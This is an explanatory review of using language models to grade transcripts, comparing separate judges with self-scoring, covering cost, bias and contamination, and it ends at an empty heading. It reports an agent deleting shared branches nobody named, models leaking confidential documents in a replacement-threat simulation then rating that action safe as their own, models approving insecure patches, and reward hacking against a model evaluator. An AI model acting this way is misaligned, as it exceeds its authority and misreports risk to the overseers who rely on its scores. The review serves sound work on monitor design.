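# Separate judge models and self-scoring: bias, contamination and cost when a language model's transcripts are graded

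## The five ways to have a model score a transcript

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's work, or its own. They do this to rank chatbots, check code before merging it, and stop software agents from taking harmful actions. The subject is the model being graded, and the judge is the model, or the separate call to a model, that grades it. The judge works from a transcript of the subject's run, which contains the user's messages, the subject's text and reasoning, its tool calls (commands to other software) and their results.

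A programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on the programmer's machine, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, some stored on the programmer's computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects some by a pattern in their names and deletes them, although the programmer named none of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's internal log of incidents with its Claude models, and argues that an automatic check should block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches. Suppose the run lasts 50 turns, where a turn is one reply or tool call with whatever comes back, and each turn adds about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and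 providers bill for. The transcript then holds about 100,000 tokens, and somebody wants a score from 0 to 10 for how risky the agent's conduct was.

The five ways to have a model score a transcript differ in which model writes the score and in what that model's context contains. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next words.

| Arrangement | Context when the model writes the score | What later turns contain | Prices that apply |
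|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the same reply | The conversation, including the request for a score, and the reply in progress | The request and the score | The subject's model, mostly at the discounted rate for text it has already read |
| Follow-up question left in the conversation | The conversation, then the scoring question | The question and the score | The subject's model, mostly at the discounted rate |
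| Follow-up question in a fork | A copy of the conversation, then the scoring question | Neither | The subject's model, mostly at the discounted rate |
| Same model, fresh context | Scoring instructions and the chosen parts of the transcript | Neither, unless the designer sends the verdict back | The subject's model, at the full rate on a first reading |
| Different model, fresh context | Scoring instructions and the chosen parts of the transcript | Neither, unless the designer sends the verdict back | The judge's model, at the full rate on a first reading |

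A score in the same reply, a follow-up question and a fork all count as self-scoring, because the model grades its work with the conversation that produced it still in context. The prompts can look almost alike. In one version used by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Attribution Bias*, models wrote a code patch and rated it within one reply. In another, the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context version, the patch was in the user's message as a proposed solution. The model reads the request for a score before starting the work only in the same-reply version.

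A fork is a copy of the conversation that the designer makes at some turn, uses for one question and throws away. If the designer asks the question after turn 20, the agent continues to turn 21 from the original conversation, which doesn't contain the question. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used forks in *Don't Ask* to ask eight models to rate their own states at every turn of 800 conversations.

### A new context and a new model are separate changes

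"Use a separate judge" can mean either of two changes, which people often confuse. The first is to replace a fork with a fresh context for the same model, which changes what the scorer reads. The second is to also switch to a different model, so that the scorer has had different training. These changes have different effects and costs.

Whether a product's judge is the same model as the agent can depend on which model the agent runs on. The check in Claude Code's auto mode runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its own context, and reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It is the same model in a fresh context when the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, and a different model in a fresh context when the agent runs on an Opus model. In an engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes a "generator" and an "evaluator" with separate prompts and duties, in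 a system whose first version used Claude Opus 4.5. According to the post, the standalone evaluator was far easier to tune towards scepticism than a generator grading itself, but separation alone did not stop it from judging model-written work generously.

Researchers also have a different model give the score in the old conversation, a setup that hardly any product would need. Khullar and colleagues inserted one model's patch into the conversation as if the rating model had written it earlier. Work is on-policy if the rater generated it and off-policy if it did not. By comparing the two, they could separate the effect of the conversation's layout from the effect of having produced the patch.

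### Tokens and the prompt cache

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the program resends the whole context with each new message, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code: the standing instructions, every earlier message and every tool result. By turn 50, the branch-cleaning agent has sent its opening text about 50 times. Prompt caching keeps this affordable because the provider stores its computation for text the model has already processed and charges less when a new request begins with exactly the same text.

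Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the cache matches a request from its start, so the model must reprocess everything after the first change. A stored entry lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it at no charge. Writing to this cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price. Reading from it costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most Claude models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

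These rules favour the fork, which opens with the 100,000 tokens that the provider has just processed. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 per million from the cache, so the input for one scoring question at the end of the run costs about 5 cents. In a fresh context, Opus 5 costs about 50 cents, because the judge's own instructions come first and the prompt no longer matches the cache. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model at $1 per million, costs 10 cents, twice as much as the fork. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* gives the same warning about changing models 100,000 tokens into a conversation, since each cache belongs to one model. These figures exclude output tokens and assume one reading of the full transcript, so the cost would differ for a judge that reads a shortened transcript or is called every turn.

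The fork keeps its discount only if everything before the question stays identical, including the tool definitions. Even changing the setting that governs tool use discards the cached messages, so a designer who wants only a number has to ask for it in the question and leave the settings unchanged.

### Origins in the grading of chatbots

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularised the practice and its name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had GPT-4 and other models grade chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions, then compared the verdicts with those of 58 human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

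The same work named three biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. The researchers tested for it by padding 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed on 91% of these, and GPT-4 failed on 9%. Self-enhancement bias is a judge's preference for its own answers, and the researchers did not settle whether the models had it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data.

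Those judges are obsolete and their percentages are out of date, but the biases have persisted. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found all three in judges that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may fail on another's.

Zheng and colleagues also distinguished pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, in which it scores one answer by itself. Comparison picks up finer differences, but n subjects make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six subjects and 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading scales better, though the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Monitoring an agent usually requires single-answer grading, because there is no second transcript to compare. The branch deletion, for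 example, happened only once. The order of two answers then cannot bias the judge, but a shift in its scores can do real damage, because a threshold commonly turns the score into a decision.

### Rubrics and error rates

A rubric explains in writing what each score means. For code patches, Khullar and colleagues assigned 1–2 to a fundamentally incorrect patch, 5–6 to one that addresses the core issue but has flaws, and 9–10 to one that should pass all tests robustly. A rubric for the branch case might reserve 9–10 for irreversible changes to shared resources that the user did not name, and 1–2 for read-only commands. Without a rubric, one model may take "risky" to mean that harm is likely, while another may take it to mean that the harm would be large.

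Once a threshold turns scores into decisions, the judge can go wrong in two directions:

- False negative rate = harmful actions missed ÷ all harmful actions. Recall, the share caught, is 1 minus this rate.
- False positive rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ all harmless actions.

Anthropic tested auto mode's full check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the check missed nine (17%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

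The two rates have different denominators, which matters when harm is rare. If ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, a judge with these rates flags about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five flags in six are false alarms.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate good items from bad ones, without setting a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. For a risk score, the direction reverses. If three good patches score 9, 8 and 6 and two bad ones score 7 and 3, the good patch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. In one coding test by Khullar and colleagues, AUROC was 0.99 for scores given in a fresh context and 0.89 for scores given in the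 same reply, equivalent to misordering about one pair in a hundred and one in nine, respectively.

AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks patches. If the judge adds two points to every score, its AUROC stays the same, but a rule to merge anything above 7 will let more bad patches through.

### Three routes of contamination

A score should depend only on what the subject did. Contamination is any other influence on the score, or any influence of the scoring on the subject. The subject's context can affect the score, the scoring question can affect the subject, and shared training can affect both. (In AI testing, "contamination" more often means that test questions have leaked into training data, which is a separate problem.)

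**From the subject's context to the score.** By turn 50, the branch agent's conversation may well contain its own case for the deletion, such as that the branches looked abandoned, and it shows the deletion as something the model has already done. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to rate an action as safer when the conversation implies that they took it. A fresh context removes the implied authorship, but the agent's arguments can still reach the judge if the designer copies them in with the transcript. Anthropic therefore strips the agent's prose from what its judge reads, so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to make a bad decision. It also strips tool results, mainly to keep out hostile instructions planted in files or web pages. When its engineers put both back, performance on the test set of unauthorised actions fell.

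**How scoring can affect the subject.** If a question about risk is asked after turn 20 of a 50-turn conversation and left in, the model will have read it when it writes the remaining 30 turns. Martorell and Bianchi measured the immediate effect with probes, which are simple readouts of a model's internal activity, for four states such as interest and focus. Compared with the user's real next message, a rating question shifted the readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. They measured only the moment when the model begins its answer, in models of at most 27 billion parameters, so their results don't show how behaviour changes ten turns later. Grading criteria can also affect the subject. In a web-design experiment that Anthropic ran before it built the application-building system, the generator received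 the evaluator's criteria, and a phrase about "museum quality" pushed its designs towards one particular look. Scoring in a fork or a fresh context keeps the question out of later turns, unless the verdict is sent back to the subject. Auto mode deliberately sends it back, giving the agent each refusal and the reason for it.

**From shared training to both.** A new context does not remove errors that come from shared training, and a new model may remove fewer than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. A judge that shares a subject's mistake marks it as correct, so the judges in this study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Choosing a judge from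 another company helped little on those questions, since models from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more often after adjusting for accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that judges from different providers had errors about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities rise. If two models have both learned that "clean up old branches" normally covers the server as well, both will approve the deletion, even if their contexts are kept separate.

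## Why a model scores its own work too leniently in the same conversation

Suppose the designer asks the branch-cleaning agent, right after the deletion, how risky that action was on a scale from 0 to 10, then asks the same model the same question in a fresh context. The two scores should agree. Khullar and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (they count ten models but list eleven). They use the term self-attribution bias for a model's leniency towards actions that appear to be its own. Every model showed this bias in some of the tasks but not all of them.

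### The same action in three positions

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. For the correctness test, the researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch, and the benchmark's software tests determined whether it worked. The model then rated the patch in the same reply, in a later turn or in a fresh context.

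AUROC was 0.99 when the model scored the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch. AUROC was lower in the original conversation because scores rose more for patches that failed the tests than for patches that passed, which brought the two groups' scores closer together.

In a second coding test, on safety, the researchers planted comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that steered the model towards insecure practices such as unsafe shell commands and database queries open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked it to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when judging it as its own earlier work in the original conversation as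 when judging it in a fresh one. Every patch was unsafe, so each extra approval was a false negative.

The computer-use tasks produced some more extreme cases. In one simulation, an assistant that handled company email and was threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated a real disclosure 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals of this size were uncommon, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The average shift can be much smaller. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier abstract on the same bias, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than they did when judging it in isolation. For a monitor that blocks actions above a risk threshold, the rare drop from 9 to 0 matters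 more than the average shift, because no sensible threshold would catch an action rated 0.

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated the insecure patches, and found that larger budgets did not consistently reduce the bias. This is a reason not to rely on longer reasoning as a fix, but they varied the budget for only one model on one task, so it could still help in other cases.

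### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

A further experiment tested whether naming the author in the prompt triggers the bias. The researchers put the insecure patch in a fresh context with a prompt that attributed it to the rating model, attributed it to another model, or named no author. Each model's average risk scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The scores dropped well below that range when the patch was in an assistant turn, the part of a conversation that holds the model's own replies. Telling a fresh judge "you wrote this" therefore adds little bias. The experiment did not test what happens when the patch stays in the assistant turn and the prompt attributes it to somebody else.

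The second experiment compared on-policy patches with off-policy ones placed in the same position in the conversation, across many pairs of models. Scores were inflated mainly when the rater and author were the same model, and the inflation was small or absent for most other pairs. For the conversational format to raise scores much in the coding tasks, the rater must therefore also have produced the work, or work very like it.

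Tests of a self-monitor can miss this leniency. A follow-up question is easy to build and inexpensive to run, and the obvious way to test it is on a fixed set of good and bad actions, which usually come from other models or from people. Both conversational formats reached an AUROC of 0.99 on another model's patches, as good as a fresh context, but 0.92 and 0.89 on the rater's own patches. A team that set its threshold from the first figure would have a weaker monitor in use than in testing, and its test results would not show the difference. To find it, the team has to let the model take its own actions during the test, score them in the format it plans to use, and compare those scores with fresh-context scores for the same actions.

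The model identified as the on-policy rater behind the 0.89 and 0.92 differs between the study's text and the caption of its main chart, so the grid of many model pairs is better evidence for the on-policy effect. In the 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, ratings shifted even though none of the raters had produced the actions. The results on fixed essays are harder to interpret, so the case for the bias rests on the coding and computer-use results. According to the text, essay ratings more commonly shifted in the model's own favour, but in a table of average shifts, seven of ten models shifted towards self-criticism.

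### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

If models are lenient towards their own work, they should also leave errors in it that they would correct elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model then continued from there, and Tsui checked whether it reached the right answer. The measure compares the two success rates:

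Self-correction blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%. The average blind spot was also 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, tested on about 2,000 problems that ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

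A designer should not expect a fresh context to recover errors at close to that rate. A planted error may be one that the model would never make and can therefore easily spot in someone else's text. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to see the rest, in which case a change of context would not help. The recovery rate for ordinary mistakes is probably closer to these percentages, at least on the mathematics and factual questions that Tsui used.

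Tsui traced the blind spot to training. The example conversations commonly used to train chatbots almost never show the model correcting itself. The median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

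Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a related test on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they left everything in place and added an exact copy of the wrong step as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the step as wrong. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective placement of the copy produced a statistically significant increase in this rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on arithmetic rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

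Each combination used only about 30 problems, and the researchers had selected problems on which the model failed to correct itself without an audit, so the rates don't describe ordinary work. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the planted error, and the change of role made little difference to final answers. That small effect matters less for scoring, because a judge has to name the error or lower the score, and a model that silently works around its own error does neither.

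Tests on reasoning models give mixed results. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every planted error wherever it appeared, though in only 10 to 13 trials per version. The small open model gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors in its own reasoning, and none of the changes improved on that significantly. Qwen3-30B, however, gained 30 points when the error came from memory. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged its own flawed reasoning 17.3% of the time and another model's 44.1% of the time. That gap can't be attributed to authorship alone, because the two sets of reasoning were different texts and QwQ's own errors may have been harder for it to detect.

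### When the job is to review a whole document

Reviewing a whole document is harder than judging one patch or one planted line, and it has been difficult to show that a fresh context helps with it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were planted in each item, 150 in all, and the same model reviewed each item under four conditions.

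Song scored the reviews with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error. The values below are averages over individual reviews, so applying the formula to the precision and recall columns does not give exactly the F1 column.

| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
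|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first pass | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the item | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second pass | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

After a correction to the study, only the second same-session pass is clearly worse than a fresh review. The original version put the first same-session pass at about 24.6%, against 28.6% for a fresh session, and called the difference significant based on one run out of three. Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song dropped that run because nobody could confirm that a model had produced the descriptions,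 which raised the same-session figure to 27.1%. The remaining gap of 1.5 points has a p-value of 0.26, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two kinds of review were equally good.

The gap that remains doesn't look much like leniency either. Fresh and same-session reviews both found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors per item. The same-session reviewer reported more problems, 5.6 against 4.5, and more of them were false alarms. In a later analysis of the same records, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that the sets of errors caught by a fresh and a same-session review overlapped by 59.9%, compared with 52.2% for two fresh reviews, so changing the context did not noticeably change which errors the model caught.

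These results are weak evidence for either side. They come from a single author's preprints, one model and planted errors, and the stored records of the reviews don't include the model's raw output. Reviewers found fewer than 30% of the planted errors in every condition. Only the same-session reviewer saw the original request. Many fresh reviews were in English, but the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some errors that those reviews found. According to Song's logs, the model planted the errors in separate sessions. The reviewer was therefore judging mistakes it had not made in the conversation, and the coding results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that self-attribution bias would be weakest in that case.

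Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, then used the same 30 items to test whether further rounds of review would help. Nearly all the reviews were in Korean this time, and an improved matching program raised all the scores, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. One fresh review reached an F1 of 0.376. When a second reviewer also received the first reviewer's questions and an author's answers, F1 fell to 0.303. The two rounds together found slightly more planted errors per item, 3.03 instead of 2.64, but false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5. Pooling the findings of two independent fresh reviews gave the lowest F1, 0.263, and keeping only findings that at least two of three independent reviews agreed on gave the highest, 0.393.

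This casts some doubt on the one clear result in the first experiment, which compared a second pass in the old session with a first pass in a new one. Extra passes add false alarms even when each has a fresh context, so some of the second pass's poor performance may come from repetition rather than the old conversation. A designer with money for three reviews would do better to run them separately and take a vote than to have one reviewer repeat its review.

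### Which explanations survive the controls

A preference for familiar wording can't explain the bias by itself. Khullar and colleagues compared scores for the same text in different positions, and any preference for its style should have raised the fresh-context score too. A model may still score text more highly when it resembles its own, which is also a problem with separate judges.

A follow-up question may repeat work already in the conversation, but the bias does not depend on this repetition. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every version with a copied claim contained the claim twice, and criticism of it generally increased. When they placed the copy inside the model's own reasoning, on arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-72B, explicit corrections rose by 6.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Marking the copy with brackets, a label or a neutral tag raised corrections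 by 17 to 23 points, and presenting it as a system memory raised them by 53. Some of the gain from moving a claim therefore comes from pointing the model to it, and the rest from the claim's apparent source.

The bias appears even in short conversations. Tsui's shortest examples are a question and a one-sentence answer, and Khullar and colleagues mostly used single actions. Models handle very long contexts less reliably, which may make self-scoring worse in long conversations.

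Another possible cause is anchoring on earlier reasoning. The model may have argued itself into an action and then reread that argument when scoring the result. However, the bias persisted when the reasoning behind a patch was no longer in the conversation when the model rated it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the faulty reasoning stayed in the context throughout, and models still rejected the wrong step far more often when a copy of it came from elsewhere. The bias therefore does not require the earlier reasoning to be present, and models can correct an error even when it is. Neither experiment tested a case like the branch agent's, in which a model may have spent many visible turns arguing that the branches were abandoned.

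Commitment fits more of the results. Psychologists use the term for people who stick with a course of action because they started it. It would explain why the bias is concentrated on a model's own patches. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate every answer to a multiple-choice question, pick one, and rate them all again. The models raised the score of the answer they had picked, even though the question hadn't changed. Effects in question answering were weaker and less consistent than in coding.

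However, Tsui found large gaps for errors that the models had never written, as did Chen and colleagues. Placing an error in the model's turn was enough. Chen and colleagues also tested whether waiting one more turn before introducing the copied claim would make the model less willing to change its position, and the gain was as large as before or slightly larger.

These results may differ from the coding results because the tasks differ. Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, and the other study gave its models a general instruction to audit their reasoning. In both studies, the model had to find one bad statement in its own text, whereas a scoring question such as "rate this patch" already identifies what to evaluate. If this explanation is right, the planted-error studies partly measure a failure to notice errors, which a scoring question would reduce, while the coding results measure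 a distortion of the score itself. No experiment has yet tested the two accounts against each other.

The mechanism inside the models is also unclear. In two small models from the Llama and Qwen families, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that differed depending on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Altering this activity made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. But moving the error changed both its role label and its position in the sequence of turns, so the experiment could not show which of the two the models respond to.

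Designers may find the failed remedies more useful than the theories. Chen and colleagues left a wrong step in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning and told the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors. The rate of explicit corrections fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. A warning specifically about arithmetic reduced the rate to zero, and an instruction to restate and verify each intermediate result raised it only to 23.3%.

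### Long runs and summarised histories

The experiments on scoring all used short exchanges. Khullar and colleagues say they did not study realistic runs of many turns or compaction, in which a program replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. In the branch agent's 50-turn run, the deletion might come at turn 12. Later turns may have built on it, which could strengthen any commitment to it. A summary might reduce the deletion to one mild sentence or move it out of the assistant turn, which could weaken the bias but also hide what happened. The published results don't show which effect would be larger. They also lag behind current models. The newest model in the self-attribution tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, and Song's reviews used Claude Opus 4.6.

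The closest evidence from long runs is about models doing work rather than scoring it. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program whose features include syntax highlighting, which colours code by its grammar. The researchers then let that session continue and started two fresh sessions from the same code. Over the next hour, the old session changed almost nothing except the highlighter, although only one of its 173 failing tests concerned the highlighting of programming languages. It passed no new tests. The fresh sessions checked 37 and 22 features against the original program, while the old session checked 6. Both fresh sessions passed new tests within half an hour.

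The old session had narrowed its attention before its history was compacted, so the summary did not cause the narrowing. An agent in that state would presumably have judged poorly what its program still lacked, but nobody asked it for a score, and only one long session was resumed on this task. On two other programs, the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was about half a point.

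## What asking the model about itself changes and what it can reveal

Reporting an emotion can change it, which is an example of what researchers call measurement reactivity. Asking an agent to score its own work may similarly disturb the internal state that the designer wanted to know about. If the question stays in the conversation, it may also change what the agent does next. The main reason to ask anyway is that the agent may have information about its work that no transcript contains.

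### How a rating question disturbs the reading

Martorell and Bianchi built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each probe, they gave the model two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad, and recorded its internal activity while it answered the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under both. The difference between the two average patterns, adjusted for how much each component varies, gives a direction in the model's activity. A token's probe score is higher when the activity at that token lies further along this direction, which in this example means towards the happy pattern.

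Each of the eight models held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. In a fork at every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, answering only with a number. They read the probe in three places: across the model's last reply, before any question; at the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question; and at the token where it begins its next reply in the original conversation. The last two readings differ only in the user message that precedes them, so comparing them isolates the effect of the question:

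Displacement = (average score after the rating question − average score after the user's real next message) ÷ standard deviation of the scores after the real message

The question about reply length produced the same median displacement of 3.1, so the topic of the question explains little of the shift. All the questions used one template that required a bare digit as the answer. Switching from conversation to producing a number may therefore cause much of the shift, but no other format was tested. The question also made probe scores more similar across conversations, typically reducing their variation to a fifth. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, while the correlation between the answer to the rating question and the next ordinary reply was 0.12.

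The ratings followed the model's state after the question had disturbed it much more closely than its state before. When the probe score after the question was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For the score before the question, the range was 0.02 to 0.11. Even in the combinations of model and state with a positive and significant association, the earlier score explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the later one. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of the same states rose.

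The models do, however, use their internal activity to produce the ratings. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the models don't keep the states apart well. The rating tracked the probe for the state being rated more closely than the other three probes in only nine of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of its own state was also almost as closely related to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant" in the third person.

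The researchers asked the questions only in forks of the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether asking changes later turns. The probe may also partly detect the number the model is about to write, since the probe's reading and the number come from the same step of computation. The researchers compressed the models to fit their hardware, which may have affected the results. The displacement shrank slightly as models grew, by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in the Llama family and 0.11 in Gemma, so the 3.1 figure may not hold for much larger models.

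A risk score also differs from a mood rating because the evidence for it stays in the context. If the designer asks the branch-cleaning agent how risky its deletion was, the context still contains the exact command. Asking is more likely to distort the agent's report of something it never wrote down, such as whether it had doubts before running the command.

A model's confidence in an answer may change less than its mood when someone asks about it. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes the answer and keeps it until asked. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on eight tasks with and without a request for their confidence. The request didn't change accuracy, but it slightly shifted the internal probabilities of base models, which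 have had no training in following instructions. It made no significant difference to any of the measures for instruction-trained models.

### When the question stays in the conversation

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a question left in the conversation changes a model's later behaviour. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour, then a task that measured it. The tasks covered risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They tested each model under 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions. The task either followed the questionnaire in the same conversation or began in a new one with the same settings.

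In the shared conversation, models that stated a stronger intention on the sycophancy questionnaire tended to act accordingly, with a correlation of 0.47 across the settings for each model. With separate conversations, the correlation was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. To find out whether the questionnaire answers or the behaviour had changed, the researchers compared each across the two arrangements. The answers correlated at 0.59 and the behaviour at −0.02. In three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the behaviour correlated at about −0.9, so settings that made the model more sycophantic in one arrangement made it less so in the other. The questionnaire had changed how the models behaved, although it contained no instruction to be consistent.

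The effect depended heavily on the task. Behaviour on the implicit-bias test correlated at 0.98 across the two arrangements, so the questionnaire hardly affected it. For honesty, the correlation was 0.45, and the link between models' self-reports and their behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a way of behaving tends to adopt it, unless training or something else outside the conversation already fixes the behaviour.

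Their questionnaires were more leading than most scoring questions. Each came in two opposed versions, such as loss-averse and gain-seeking for the card game, while "how risky was that, from 0 to 10?" only hints that somebody cares about risk. Both the questions and the model's answers stayed in the conversation, so the design can't separate their effects. A question about risk may make the branch agent more careful. Its owner may welcome that, but the rest of the run no longer shows how the agent behaves when nobody asks. If the agent has just rated its own deletion 1 for risk, that score may instead make a second deletion more likely. The questionnaire results don't show which would happen.

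In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model revised essays over several rounds in response to a model evaluator, whose scores stayed in the conversation. The evaluator's scores rose while human annotators' scores fell. This happened within a single context, without any training, so showing a model its scores can be enough to shift its output towards what the scorer rates highly. The models tested are now old, and the severity of the effect did not vary with model size as the researchers had expected.

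*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) offers weaker evidence, from reminders that prompted a model to reflect on the character it was playing. In an exploratory analysis, one of the persona scores fell by an average of 4.77 points between checkpoints when no reminder came in between, and by 0.55 points when one did. This contrast is exaggerated because the intervals without a reminder included the drop at the start of every conversation. A reminder is also more directive than a request for a score.

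No published experiment appears to have left a risk question in a long agent run and measured the tool calls that followed. A researcher could test this simply by copying a run at turn 20, leaving the question and its answer in one copy, putting nothing or a neutral question in the other, and continuing both to turn 50. They would need to repeat this enough times to compare the rates of harmful actions. Until somebody does, designers who leave scoring questions in a run have to assume that the questions may affect the rest of it.

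### What a fork fixes

A fork removes this uncertainty, because later turns never contain the question. It also keeps the model from trying to stay consistent with its earlier scores, because when the designer asks again at turn 30, the model can't see that it answered 2 at turn 20.

Asking the question in a fork does not improve the score. The model still sees the action as its own, so the self-attribution bias remains. The displacement that Martorell and Bianchi measured also occurred in forks, so discarding the question afterwards does not correct the answer.

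The rest of the conversation can affect the score too. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model stated its confidence in the same partial solutions under different contexts, and its average confidence was lower in the baseline context than in those with additional material. In the work on linguistic and internal confidence, researchers added approving, critical or irrelevant remarks to the prompt. Approval raised the model's stated confidence the most, but the other remarks raised it as well, and stated confidence became less closely related to the model's internal probabilities. If the programmer thanked the agent at turn 19, a fork at turn 20 contains the thanks, while a fresh context can leave them out.

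### Training a model to confess

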